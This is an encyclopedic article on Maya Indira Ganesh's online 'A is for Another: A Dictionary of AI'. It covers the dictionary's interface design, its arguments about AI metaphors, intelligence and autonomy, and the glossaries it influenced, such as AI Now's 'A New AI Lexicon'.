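# "A is for Another: A Dictionary of AI" by Maya Indira Ganesh

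## What the dictionary is, who made it and how the site works

*A is for Another: A Dictionary of AI* is an online dictionary and art-research project that the technology researcher Maya Indira Ganesh published from Berlin in April 2020. It contains short texts under headwords, in which Ganesh sets scholarship on artificial intelligence (AI) beside art and popular culture rather than fixing what each word means. Each text links to works elsewhere on the web, and a second page gathers all these links into a clickable diagram. In her introduction to the site, which Donestech's *A Is For Another* reproduces, Ganesh gives the question behind the project as "what is AI?" and then rewords it to ask how people understand what it means to be human, and non-human, through AI.

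Ganesh came to AI from activism. She was born in New Delhi in 1975 and worked with the Tactical Technology Collective in Berlin, UNICEF India and the women's rights programme of the Association for Progressive Communications, according to Akademie Schloss Solitude's *Maya Indira Ganesh*. She spent 15 years with Indian and international NGOs working on gender justice, technology and human rights, according to University of Cambridge's *Maya Indira Ganesh*. She was writing a doctorate at Leuphana University in Lüneburg, Germany, when the dictionary appeared. She defended her thesis, *The ethical apparatus* (2023), in March 2022. It treats the driverless car as a device for generating notions of "autonomy" and "ethical decision-making". A book based on the thesis, *Auto-Correct*, came out in March 2025. She is now an associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence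 at the University of Cambridge, where she earlier co-directed a master's course in AI ethics and society.

The project starts from the observation that people shape AI "in terms of the human", so it also has to deal with ideas of the human, which vary by place and over time. Ganesh wants to show that "intelligence", "humans", "machines", "data" and "mind" exist differently across sciences, practices and cosmologies (cultures' accounts of what exists and how beings are related). She criticizes the "culturally homogenous approaches to AI" that she sees coming out of Silicon Valley and Hollywood. In European and American science fiction, she writes, robots generally convey a fear that machines will displace or erase human beings. Popular culture, cosmology and the robotics industry have combined differently in Japan, and a reader who knows only Western films may mistake a regional fear for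 a fact about robots.

Such films matter to Ganesh because she describes AI as a technology, a metaphor and a "socio-technical imaginary". The technology is a suite of methods that includes machine learning, computer vision and language processing. A socio-technical imaginary is a shared picture of the future that shapes how people build and govern a technology. Legislators who picture AI as Skynet, the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films, will presumably write different laws from those who picture a household helper, even if the software is the same. Ganesh makes a similar argument about metaphor. As a junior fellow, she was to lead a separate project compiling the dominant metaphors for AI in different cultures, according to Berggruen Institute's *Maya Indira Ganesh*.

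Ganesh uses "non-human" in two senses. The first covers beings that are not people, such as animals, fungi and machines. She points out that mushrooms and robots are equally subjects of the posthumanities, scholarship that no longer takes the human being as the measure of everything. The anthropologist Anna Tsing's study of matsutake mushroom cultivation inspired many of the entries. The second sense covers people whose humanity others have denied. For this sense, Ganesh draws on Alexander Weheliye and Sylvia Wynter, who wrote histories of the category of "man" through transatlantic slavery and the colonial plantation. A passage from Weheliye's 2014 book, which Bender (2025) quotes in lecture slides on dehumanization, describes racialization as a set of political relations that sort humanity into "full humans, not-quite-humans, and nonhumans". Ganesh deliberately places the two histories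 side by side, while saying that they are "very different".

In her 2020 introduction, Ganesh says she offers no new theory of how engineers could or should design AI. She also does not describe how machine learning or computer vision works in the world, whether these systems show bias, whether they "have ethics or not", or how they might help with the climate, because plenty of other sites already do. She wants to create "forks and distractions" in how people imagine and produce AI. A later description on the Cambridge profile is more ambitious, presenting the dictionary as a way to help people rethink the politics, power and limits of AI and "especially contemporary harms". The two accounts do not strictly conflict, since a reader can think about harm without learning how to measure bias, but the introduction does not offer a guide to AI's harms.

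### The people behind it

Ganesh signs the introduction alone and calls the reading behind the dictionary her "own journey of learning", though she changes to "we" when she states the aims. Padmini and Pratyush designed the website, and Pratyush also programmed the cues that help readers navigate the diagram. The introduction gives only their first names, and the "Credits" heading on Donestech has no names under it, so their surnames are unconfirmed and it is unclear whether anyone else contributed. Ganesh also acknowledges unnamed "human curators and guides" who made material available to her and suggested connections.

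Ganesh cites works by Tsing, Weheliye, Wynter and Jennifer Rhee, from whom she takes the phrase "robotic imaginary". There is no sign that any of them helped make the dictionary or knew that Ganesh was compiling it.

### Entries, tags and the two views

The site consists of entries, each a text with hyperlinks to works elsewhere. Ganesh describes the entries as "curated, unique and whimsical". The three examples in the University of Cambridge profile are "AI art", "cyborg" and "human-machine collaboration", and there is no published count of the rest.

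Every outbound link carries a handful of tags. Ganesh's examples are "non-human", "ecology", "posthumanism" and "robots". The tags are attached to the links, not to the entries, and this choice determines what the reader sees in each of the site's two displays.

The first display, the grid view, lays the entries out side by side. Ganesh likens using it to consulting a dictionary, which she calls "solitary, specific and top-down". The reader picks an entry, reads Ganesh's text and follows any links that look promising.

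In the relational view, each tag appears as a yellow bubble, and the more references share the tag, the larger the bubble. Clicking a yellow bubble brings up smaller white ones, each of which links out to a single reference. (Ganesh adds that the tag bubbles "are not clickable", which is confusing after an instruction to click on them. She probably means that a yellow bubble has no page of its own.) Each link has several tags, so a book tagged "robots" and "posthumanism" makes both bubbles bigger. The sizes therefore show how often a theme recurs in the collection, but adding them up would count some works more than once.

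The diagram, as Ganesh describes it, does not include her own entries. A reader who starts there goes from a one-word tag straight to someone else's work, without reading Ganesh's explanation of why she linked to it. She compares the grid view to swimming in a pool and the relational view to swimming out into the ocean. Borrowing Tsing's terms, she calls the relational view an "open-ended assemblage", a gathering of things that no single plan holds together, rather than a "logical machine", in which each part has a fixed place. Such an assemblage is supposed to point beyond itself, to what Tsing calls the "so-much-more-out-there", and the diagram does this literally, since every white bubble links to something off the site.

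### The case against the search box

The design follows an argument about museum and library websites that Mitchell Whitelaw makes in *Generous Interfaces for Digital Cultural Collections* (2015). Search, he writes, is "ungenerous: it withholds information, and demands a query". He compares most online collections, some of which hold millions of items, to an art gallery where the visitor never gets past the lobby. An attendant there asks the visitor to write a query on a slip of paper. The visitor does not know the collection and writes down something arbitrary, and the attendant brings back artworks on trolleys, ten at a time.

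The joke has a basis in older information science. In 1982 Belkin, Oddy and Brooks identified two assumptions behind ordinary search: that people can specify exactly what information they require, and that what they need has the same form as the text of a document. Both are doubtful. People often start from a gap in their knowledge, and that gap keeps them from describing what they need. Whitelaw cites a survey of some 34,000 visitors to Dutch museum websites, in which 29% wanted specific information and 21% came to browse casually. He grants that search serves the first group well but complains that the second gets so little.

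Whitelaw's remedy is the generous interface, a display that lets people browse a collection without first typing a query. It should give an overview, then let people move in to single items without losing their bearings. For a library in Manly, a district of Sydney, he built a mosaic of about 7,000 historic photographs. Each tile represents a cluster of photographs, which pass slowly across it, and larger clusters have larger tiles. For the National Gallery of Australia's 40,000 prints, he and Ben Ennis Butler made three separate interfaces. One sorts the artists, another charts the works by decade, and the last shows an artist with their collaborators, so the reader can move from one printmaker to another. Whitelaw prefers several partial views to one complete view because they remind the reader that every view of a collection is constructed and could have been different.

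The debt to Whitelaw is clear in the yellow bubbles, which show quantity by size as Whitelaw's tiles do, and in the grid and diagram, which give two partial views of the same material. But Whitelaw was dealing with collections so big that a list of results hides nearly all of them, and Ganesh describes her collection as small. The older point about not knowing what to ask for still applies to the dictionary. Hardly anyone who wants to learn about AI would think of searching for "matsutake". If Ganesh is right that a study of mushroom growers can change how a person thinks about machines, she has to put it where people will come across it by accident.

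Her version is also less generous than its model in two respects. Whitelaw's tiles show samples of their contents before anyone clicks, but Ganesh doesn't mention previews for the bubbles. Whitelaw also kept search available, and the gallery's site offers the interfaces for the print collection as an alternative to it. Ganesh describes only the two views. If there is no search, a reader who wants something specific, such as everything the dictionary links to by Wynter, would have to look for it by eye.

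### A path through the site, and its costs

A reader might open the grid, choose "cyborg" (a being that is part organism and part machine), follow one of the entry's links, then return and go on to "human-machine collaboration" because it sounds related. They might then switch to the relational view and click on "robots", expecting engineering and science fiction. Next to it is the tag "non-human", which may include works on animals or slavery that they weren't looking for, and "ecology" is one more click away. This route is only an illustration, since which works sit under which tag is not documented, but the design allows a reader who starts with a question about machines to end up reading about forests.

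Following the connections can also lead to very little. Ganesh acknowledges that "not all connections are strong" and that the path is sometimes more interesting than the place where it ends. The tags are part of the problem. Two works tagged "non-human" may support each other, contradict each other or simply use the same word, and the tag doesn't show which. Cross-references in a printed encyclopedia have the same fault, but the editor's article is at least on the same page. In the diagram, readers have to work out the connection alone, which may be a pleasure for those who have read some Tsing but is likely to puzzle newcomers.

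The site's reliance on outside links is a risk. Ganesh complains of the paywalls she met during her research, and readers who follow her links may meet the same ones. If a linked page moves or disappears, an entry still has its text, but a white bubble in the diagram has no other content. Ganesh also says the diagram works best on a desktop screen, so people using a phone will get the more conventional half of the site, the written entries.

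Ganesh chose the dictionary's works herself, whereas a museum's holdings are assembled by curators over generations. A large bubble therefore shows that she read and saved a lot on a theme, but doesn't measure how much the theme matters in scholarship or in the world. Whitelaw warns that overviews tend to favour the common and hide the rare. In the Manly mosaic, for example, about 380 photographs fitted no cluster and were put in a single tile for "others". This tendency is awkward for a dictionary that aims to bring forward less familiar traditions. If Ganesh had found only one or two works on Gulf futurism, one of the movements she mentions, its bubble would be among the smallest on the screen. The first version does seem to have been thin in places, since a later Cambridge award was meant to add material on Indigenous knowledge, the Caribbean and parts of Asia.

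Ganesh's research for the collection "primarily involved searching online", though she also visited exhibitions, attended lectures and talked to futurologists who were imagining autonomous cars through animal intelligence. This is somewhat ironic, since the site doesn't make its readers use a search box. She writes that proprietary algorithms decide what appears high up in the results, and that there is a politics to who gets to create knowledge online at all. She used the unnamed guides to get around this, but without their names or a list of what they suggested, it is hard to judge how much they helped.

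Ganesh answers most of these objections by saying that the dictionary is "neither exhaustive nor comprehensive". She calls it a snapshot of "small and situated data", built up over years of summer schools, workshops and seminars, and she invites readers to send in new entries or proposals for research and teaching. This is a fair reply to complaints that a favourite book is missing, but a weaker one to questions about selection, because readers can accept that the dictionary is incomplete and still want to know what perspective shaped it. The introduction partly explains this by describing the exhibitions, the paywalls and the search results, but it gives no rule for what was included.

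## How the dictionary treats intelligence, the human, autonomy and ethics

Ganesh's argument about metaphor explains much of what she chose to include. In the introduction that Donestech reproduces, she argues that people describe an unfamiliar technology by comparing it to something they know. The comparison becomes "entangled in how we study it", so researchers and engineers shape the technology to match. The metaphor then affects whether and how governments regulate it. Her examples include "data is the new oil" and "information just wants to be free". A government that thinks of data as oil will ask who owns it, but may never ask whether some of it should be left uncollected.

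Chatbots are good evidence for the second step. A language model takes in text and continues it, and a company could present it as a search tool or a form to fill in. Most companies chose a conversation instead and copied messaging apps, including the turn-taking and the pause that looks like thought, so the comparison with a person is now part of the product. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), an essay on how people talk about generative AI, claims more generally that metaphors shape "what we see, what we miss and what we build".

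For the third step, Ganesh asks how a reader who imagined AI as a child, an octopus or a centaur would regulate it, and she leaves the answers open. Suppose a self-driving car has hit a cyclist. If AI is a child, the people who raised it are responsible. The law would make developers supervise their systems and would allow a system more freedom as it passed tests, much as teenagers earn driving licences. An octopus is clever, but nobody brought it up, and most of its nerve cells are in its arms, so people can't assume that it thinks as they do. If AI is an octopus, the law might follow the rules for keeping wild animals, which require the owner to confine the animal and pay for any damage. The comparison might also suggest protecting the AI, since British law has recognized octopuses as sentient since 2022. A centaur is half human, and chess players use the word for a person who plays with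 a computer's help. If AI is a centaur, the law would require the human to hold a licence and stay in control, and the driver would be to blame for the cyclist's injuries.

Who gets the blame depends heavily on the comparison, which is Ganesh's point. But each comparison also supports more than one rule. Courts hold parents to account, but they also treat children leniently, so a company might welcome having its product compared to a child. All three comparisons are also to living creatures. A legislator who compared the same software to a lift or a medicine would think of inspections, approvals and recalls, which none of Ganesh's examples suggest.

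Ganesh returned to these pictures in an essay with the historian Nils Gilman, which opens with machines from films: HAL 9000, which turns on its master in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Samantha in *Her*, who turns out to have thousands of other boyfriends, and Ava in *Ex Machina*, who kills her maker. Gilman and Ganesh contrast these with a poem that Richard Brautigan wrote in 1967 as poet in residence at Caltech, in which deer stroll past computers and "machines of loving grace" watch over people. The poem complicates Ganesh's complaint about a homogenous Silicon Valley and Hollywood, because this friendly picture also came from California. The essay favors neither picture, and the Berggruen Institute's *Making Sense of the Unknown* summarizes its position as being that people should understand the metaphors under the debate "rather than becoming convinced by one or another".

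### Four words

In the dictionary's introduction, Ganesh calls intelligence "a moving target defined by tasks". She writes that a computer once counted as intelligent because it beat the world's best chess player, and that by 2020 it had to drive a car or respond to a facial expression. The reproduced text dates the chess victory to 1987, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The error may be Ganesh's or the copyist's, and it doesn't affect her argument. Later events support that argument. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but few people think this settles whether computers are intelligent.

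Ganesh asks "What is served by this idea?" but does not answer. It might serve whoever is selling the next task, but there is also a more innocent explanation. Human champions seemed to need broad judgement to play chess, so people assumed that a machine would need it too. Deep Blue succeeded with very fast search and rules for scoring positions, which showed that chess measured something narrower than people had thought. Revising a test after such a discovery is ordinary science. Ganesh's suspicion would be stronger with an example of somebody changing the test for gain.

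Ganesh takes her questions about the human from Jennifer Rhee, who studies robots in fiction, art and engineering. For any robot figure, Rhee asks which histories of devalued and exploited labour it draws on, and "Who is being dehumanized in this robot figure?" The questions fit the word "robot" itself, which comes from the Czech for forced labour and entered English through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* They also fit the film *Ex Machina*. One man builds Ava, a robot with a woman's face and body, and locks her up, and another man comes to test her. Much of the film concerns a captive woman, which viewers may overlook if they take it as a warning about machines.

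Ganesh also proposes reading cognitive psychology's history of intelligence alongside the history of "the women who were known as computers". A computer was originally a person who calculated for a living, and by the middle of the twentieth century many computers were women. Employers tended to class their job as clerical, but when machines began to do the same arithmetic, newspapers called them electronic brains. The machines' speed explains some of the excitement, but it is still odd that the work gained so much prestige when it passed from women to machines. The comparison suggests that whether people call a task intelligent depends partly on who or what performs it.

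Sylvia Wynter and Alexander Weheliye trace the question of who counts as human to colonialism. Wynter, a Jamaican theorist, argues that European thinkers treated one kind of person, the rational and propertied European man, as the human being in general. Other people then appeared less human or not human at all. Weheliye, a scholar of Black studies, argues that race is this sorting of people rather than a bodily fact that precedes it. Their work bears on any claim that a machine has reached "human level", because someone has to choose which humans set the level. Neither wrote a theory of machine learning, and Ganesh makes the connection by placing their histories alongside AI. This raises the question of who is missing from a benchmark or data set, but answering it requires evidence about the particular system.

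This treatment is feminist in its method as well as in its interest in women. Ganesh asks whose work counted as skilled and who decided, and she doesn't assume that a view can be independent of the viewer's position. When she calls her material "small and situated data", she is probably echoing Donna Haraway's feminist argument that all knowledge comes from a particular position. Her University of Cambridge biography gives "feminist technoscientific and participatory approaches" as her motivation. Drawing on Wynter and Weheliye, she also avoids treating women as a single group with one history, since slavery and the plantation divided women too.

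The introduction contains little about autonomy beyond a mention of autonomous cars. Ganesh discussed the word in a separate online talk for artists and researchers. In the statement Digital Earth published for the talk, she approaches "autonomous" technologies through the struggles of Indian farmers and attacks on women, Black people, Dalits and Indigenous people. In *Recap #3 Digital Earth Talks x Maya Indira Ganesh*, Khan reports that Ganesh objected to the fantasy of perfect autonomy because nobody is really self-reliant when "mutual aid is all that keeps us going".

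A driverless car, for example, depends on people who labelled images for its training, on maps, on road crews who repaint the lines, and often on staff who help from a control room when it gets stuck. Calling the car autonomous hides these people, some of whom do the poorly paid work that Rhee asks about. The word also has a narrower technical sense, in which a system acts for a time without instructions, and a car can be autonomous in this sense while depending on hundreds of people. The confusion starts when a company uses the technical sense to suggest that the car doesn't depend on anyone.

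Ganesh deliberately leaves ethics, among other subjects, out of the introduction. Her reasons are easier to find in her other work. The University of Cambridge describes her doctoral research as examining AI as "ontologically multiple, and fragmented", meaning that the name covers different things in different settings. If so, "AI" is not a single thing that can be judged ethical or unethical. Her later book, *Auto-Correct* (2025), is about the influence of stories about ethics in technology and what this means for the governance of social relations, spaces and bodies.

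A familiar puzzle shows how such leverage might work. A car's brakes fail, and its software must steer it into either one pedestrian or five. Once "ethics" means this choice, it becomes a problem for programmers, who can work on it for years. The puzzle leaves out other ethical questions, such as whether the city wants the cars, who tests them on whose streets, and who pays after a crash.

Ganesh makes a similar point about the "black box", a common name for a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings aren't. In a sentence HOLO quotes from an *ACM Interactions* essay, she says the metaphor leads people to demand explanations of algorithms "rather than of the institutions that create and maintain them". Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag fraud and wrongly stops a family's payments. The metaphor suggests that the remedy is to explain how the software produced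 its score, but the family may care more about who bought the system, why nobody checked the flag and where to appeal. Still, the metaphor is partly accurate, since developers can't fully explain how large models arrive at their outputs. An explanation of the score would also be useful to an appeal tribunal. People can demand explanations of both the software and the institution, and Ganesh's complaint is strongest where an agency explains its software instead of its own decisions.

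### Whether metaphors determine anything

Ganesh writes that metaphors "determine" how people develop, build and regulate a technology. Psychologists have tested a modest version of this causal claim. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described five experiments in which people read a short report on crime in an invented city. One version called crime a beast preying on the city, and the other called it a virus infecting the city. Readers of the beast version were more likely to propose policing and prison, while readers of the virus version were more likely to propose social reform. When asked what had influenced them, people seldom mentioned the metaphor and tended to point to the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions.

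Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers doubted the design and published four follow-up experiments in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. They found no effect of the metaphor, as people became keener on enforcement after reading about crime whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the effect reappeared, and argued that public opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime. An effect that appears or disappears depending on the wording and the year is probably real but small. The experiments also tested people who had a minute to think about an imaginary city, whereas legislators have precedents, lobbyists and budgets to consider.

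In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over 12 months. They sorted the answers into 20 dominant metaphors and used language models to score how human, warm and competent each one made AI sound. Over the year, the human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34% and their warmth by 41%. Together, the metaphors and scores explained about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. This fits Ganesh's argument but doesn't show that metaphors shape trust, because people who already trust a chatbot may choose friendlier metaphors. The 20 dominant metaphors also suggest that American ideas of AI are less uniform than she implies.

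### "Super Intelligence"

The US government has since provided an example of the moving target Ganesh describes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Donald Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must instead write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's reasoning that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence.

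The order defines Super Intelligence by citing the existing statute on artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans define. AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, but under the order an email filter plausibly qualifies. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, advised clients that the order changes the terminology but not the scope of federal law, unless Congress amends the statutes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms on federal websites. Half of the 12 science projects in one Department of Energy announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had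 "AI" in their names.

So far, the case counts against "determine", because the president changed the word without changing which machines the law covered. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, and Wiley expects the proposals to reach the laws on AI research and standards. If Congress adopts a definition based on the new name, the word will have changed before the law, as Ganesh's argument predicts.

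Even then, the word would not be the only cause. The administration already wanted to promote the technology and avoid new international controls, and it picked a name that suited the policy. Ganesh's three steps leave out that a metaphor can result from a political choice as well as influence one. The new name could also work against the administration. Trump remarked that the technology "might be too super", and voters who hear about super intelligence every day may ask for stricter rules.

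The order creates immediate confusion. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey calls it a terminology challenge for governance programmes, the internal systems that track how organizations use AI. A company that sells to both the federal government and California's may now need two words for the same product.

### Many meanings or one definition

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, would probably not accept either word. She argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies "and it never has". In her account, it began as marketing. John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a name for their 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, one that would connect their various problems, appeal to a funder and set them apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. The label now covers protein prediction, chess programs, translation, face matching and chatbots, which makes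 separate products look like one flexible mind.

Bender also offers some historical support for Ganesh. Scientists have compared the brain or nerves to hydraulic machinery, a piano, a military hierarchy, telephone wiring and, most recently, a computer, and each comparison seemed natural in its time. These metaphors entered research, as Ganesh says, but researchers also dropped them, which would be hard to explain if a metaphor determined the research that followed.

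Bender and Ganesh disagree about the remedy. Bender wants speakers to name the specific technology and give a working definition for the purpose at hand. Ganesh keeps the broad term and adds meanings from mushroom cultivation, Japanese robotics and the history of slavery. On Bender's view, this may make matters worse, because a reader who compares AI to an octopus still pictures a single creature rather than many products. Ganesh could answer that people will picture something whatever linguists advise, so they are better off having several pictures and noticing that they are pictures. Bender's case has also weakened in one respect. She says that the systems under the label are "all purpose-built", but a single large language model now translates, writes software and proves theorems. The label still covers unrelated things, though some of them have become much more general.

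A regulator might object to both writers, and more strongly to Ganesh. An inspector has to know whether a system falls under the law, and an engineer needs a specification to test against. Neither can work with a word that means different things in different cosmologies. The American statute shows that a definition can work by avoiding the contested words. It doesn't define intelligence or require a system to resemble or match a human being.

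Ganesh could easily reply that she never offered a definition and said she had no theory of how AI should be designed. A harder reply is that definitions leave things out, and that people stop noticing what is missing once a category becomes routine. An AI Now Institute essay that cites Ganesh on metaphor gives the extreme case of racial classification in apartheid South Africa. Before fixing its terms, a drafting committee could use the dictionary to ask whose labour "autonomous" hides or which people are behind "human-level performance". The dictionary has no method for the committee's next step, which is to choose one meaning and write it down.

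## Use in teaching and public discussion, and the glossaries that followed

The most definite plan for extending the dictionary came with a research and collaboration award from Cambridge, which was to pay for new material on Indigenous epistemologies (accounts of what knowledge is and how people come by it) and for theory and art from the Caribbean and parts of Asia. Ganesh planned to develop this material in online workshops with students, researchers, activists and artists, according to her University of Cambridge profile. Until then she had picked the works herself, so the workshops would have given other people a say in the dictionary's contents. They might also have raised a new difficulty, because some Indigenous communities restrict who may tell a story or look at an object, and such rules are hard to apply on a public website made of links.

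The award came from a seminar on the history of AI, which two Cambridge departments hosted from May 2020 to December 2021. The organizers had $225,000 for the whole programme, according to the Mellon Foundation's *University of Cambridge* (2019), but Ganesh's share is unknown. They wanted the awards to bring in people from beyond the seminar's "Anglo-American-situated core participants", according to the University of Cambridge's *Community Research Seminar* (2021). Applications closed on 14 February 2020, according to HPSCESEE's *2020 Summer School on the Histories of AI* (2020), two months before Ganesh published the site. Yet her undated profile calls the dictionary an existing resource, and describes her as still completing the doctorate that she defended in March 2022. She therefore probably received the award in 2020.

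It is unclear whether the workshops took place. The seminar held two sessions for award winners, in February and April 2021, and Ganesh was not among the six people who presented. University of Cambridge's *Activities* lists no workshop on the dictionary, and she doesn't appear in the programme of the July 2021 summer school. Ganesh could still have run the workshops herself without telling the seminar's webmaster. The result the seminar reports is a special issue of a history journal, which came out in December 2023. Anyone with an archived copy of the site from April 2020 could compare it with the present one to see what Ganesh added.

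Coursalytics, a directory of executive courses, lists a recorded lecture titled "A Is For Another: Making knowledge about AI and knowledge-making" in its profile of Ganesh. The profile describes her as a teaching professor at the University of Cambridge but also files her under Harvard's school of public health. The directory gives only the lecture's title, so its host, date and content are unknown. The title suggests that Ganesh discussed both the dictionary and how people come to know things about AI.

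The evidence from reading lists is slightly better. Donestech, a feminist technology collective in Catalonia, reproduced the whole introduction and linked to the original. The shared notes of a reading group, hosted by the Rotterdam collective Varia, list the dictionary among suggested resources, beside Ruha Benjamin's work on refusing to take part in research and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of errors in commercial software that classifies faces by gender. The same list includes a March 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, so someone was still recommending the dictionary about a year after its launch, if not later. The list doesn't show whether anyone in the group opened it.

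No known course syllabus assigns the dictionary. Ganesh may well have used it with her own students at Cambridge, but there is no published account of her doing so. There are also no visitor figures or studies of what readers learned.

### A New AI Lexicon

The clearest case of the dictionary's influence is "A New AI Lexicon", a series of essays from the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social effects of AI. When Noopur Raval and Amba Kak invited people to write for the series in January 2021, they said it was inspired by Ganesh's dictionary, then nine months old, and by *Keywords* (1976), in which the Welsh critic Raymond Williams traced how words such as "culture" and "class" had changed in meaning.

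Raval may have come across the dictionary through Cambridge. She held an award from the same seminar as Ganesh. The award was originally for a project on how colonial and later Indian governments counted and classified people, but her February 2021 presentation to the seminar was titled "New AI Lexicon". Neither she nor Ganesh has described a meeting, and Raval could just as easily have found the site on her own.

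Raval and Kak objected that much critical writing on AI came from Europe and North America and treated the laws and infrastructure there as the norm. They also objected that it used "AI" mainly for machine learning and similar systems, which left out older ways of sorting people, including paper ones. They asked whether "fairness", "transparency" and "accountability" carry the same meaning, or any useful meaning, in the global South (roughly, the poorer and mostly formerly colonized countries). Transparency, for example, requires an agency to have usable records to disclose, but Raval and Kak point out that in many post-colonial states the records are unreliable and people fight over how to keep them.

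Authors had to send at least two pitches of 300 words each. The finished essays had to be 1,000 to 1,500 words long and draw on archives, fieldwork, journalism or statistics. They could reinterpret a familiar word or propose a missing one. The institute offered editorial help to everyone and money to a limited number of people, with preference for junior scholars and contributors from minoritized communities. *Launching 'A New AI Lexicon'* (Raval and Kak, 2021) reports that more than 130 pitches arrived and that the editors chose over 40 essays. Many people wanted to write this kind of essay for a well-known institute, but the number of pitches is little evidence of how many had seen the dictionary.

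The series borrowed the idea of the dictionary more than its form. Ganesh writes short texts that send the reader elsewhere, while each essay in the series is a signed, self-contained argument that a reader can disagree with. Several authors could also take the same word in different directions. The first two essays, published in June 2021, both deal with care. In "Care", Hannah Zeavin argues that the more people use a platform for care, the more data it collects for predicting and controlling them. In "Maintenance", Anna and Kelly Pendergrast argue that whoever brings an AI system into the world becomes responsible for looking after it. A reader who sees care treated both as a possible means of control and as a duty will be more careful with a phrase like "caring AI".

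Raval and Kak also chose terms closer to policy than Ganesh's. An official writing a rule about accountability could use an essay on how the word fails in a particular country, but would probably struggle to use an entry on cyborgs. Unlike Ganesh, the editors also published their preferences for what to include. But judging by what they asked for, the lexicon contains far less of the art and fiction that make the dictionary unusual.

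### An electric brain

One essay in the series, Yung Au's *Naming, Categorizing, and New Futures for AI* (also known as "An Electric Brain"), cites Ganesh directly. It examines the Cantonese words for computing, in which a telephone is "electric speech", a television is "electric sight" and a computer is an "electric brain". These words group all three as electrical things, while the English prefix "tele", meaning "far", groups only the telephone and television by distance.

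Au, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, bases her general claim that metaphors shape technology on a talk about AI metaphors that Ganesh gave at the CTM Festival in January 2021. She adds the dictionary as further reading. She then extends the claim from metaphors to ordinary names. The first half of the Cantonese term for AI means "artificial", but it can also mean "manual labour" or "salary". Au suggests hearing it as a reminder of the people who label data and keep the systems running.

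This is ingenious, but it's weak evidence that Cantonese speakers think of AI differently. People rarely hear the parts of a familiar word, and few English speakers think of cups when they open a cupboard. Au concedes that the term may never have been meant to point to labour and that her translations are only one way of reading the characters. The idea also reached China from the United States, by several routes, so the Cantonese term doesn't name an independent discovery. To show that the name matters, Au would need evidence that Cantonese speakers pay more attention to data workers than English speakers do, and she doesn't claim this.

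Her best example is about cameras. When cheap models with automatic focus and exposure reached Hong Kong in the 1970s and 1980s, people called them "dumb machines" or "silly machines" because the user no longer needed any skill, whereas companies now sell automation as a sign of intelligence. Here the names reflect a difference in how people judged a machine. The example supports Ganesh's view that what counts as intelligence keeps changing, and it does so better than the chess match in Ganesh's introduction.

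The essay also reached some people who build AI. The data scientist Daniel Whitenack and his co-host Chris Benson, a strategist at Lockheed Martin, discussed it at length in *Exploring a new AI lexicon*, a 2021 episode of the podcast Practical AI. Benson didn't accept that a computer is an electric brain. Both liked Au's suggestion that AI might be "more labor and less enchantment", and Whitenack said that some of his students look disappointed when he explains that training a model is mostly automated trial and error. The hosts then proposed plainer words, such as "recipe" for the work of building a system and "filter" for a model.

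But "filter" is a metaphor too. A coffee filter only holds back part of what someone pours in, while a language model can produce a sentence that nobody gave it. Even people who want to make AI seem less magical end up using metaphors, which is roughly what Ganesh would expect. The episode is an example of public discussion, though it is about the lexicon rather than the dictionary.

### What other glossaries teach

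Google and the Oxford Internet Institute published their *A-Z of AI* in the same spring as Ganesh's dictionary, but for very different readers. The institute describes it as a guide for curious people who want "a baseline understanding of the technology". It explains one topic for each letter in about 150 words, such as machine learning for M and the Turing test for T. Google's staff chose the topics, and Gina Neff's team at Oxford advised Google's writers, according to It's Nice That's *A beginner's guide to AI, from Google and the Oxford Internet Institute*.

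Both projects also use an octopus as an example. In the *A-Z* it illustrates "human-in-the-loop", an arrangement in which people check or correct a system's work. Software that identifies sea life may quickly learn to recognize an octopus by its odd shape but still confuse two similar fish. This teaches beginners that some mistakes are predictable and that a person may have to deal with them. Ganesh's octopus example shows readers that laws depend on comparisons, though it teaches them nothing about how software works.

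Mike Dorrance, a design lead at Google, said that the guide was never meant to go deep. He treats AI as something already in daily life that people need explained, while Ganesh also treats it as a metaphor. A writer can explain a term in 150 words but has little room to say who disputes it. Google, which sells the technology, also helped decide which 26 topics were central to it. Dorrance's visual model was a René Magritte painting in which the labels don't match the objects. The painting could introduce Ganesh's whole project, but Dorrance's team used the mismatch as a memory aid.

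A 2021 master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland took the form of an AI dictionary. The first set of entries draws on critical writing on AI and covers participation, ethics, accountability, explainability and "AI" itself. For the second set, the student wrote fiction with a language model to imagine less Western futures for the technology. The aims are close to Ganesh's, but the student does not credit her in the abstract and may have chosen the dictionary form independently, since it is a common one.

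Ganesh worked on a later glossary, which the Gropius Bau, an exhibition hall in Berlin, produced for a programme on AI in 2023. The team asked two chatbots, ChatGPT and Bard, to define each term briefly "in an ethical and accessible way". They edited the answers with Ganesh's guidance, merged them into one entry per term and put their own revisions in italics, according to Berliner Festspiele's *Ether’s Bloom*. DeepL, a translation tool, produced the German version. Ganesh also gave a lecture in the programme on how to make knowledge when machines write, according to Berliner Festspiele's *The Beginning of Theory*.

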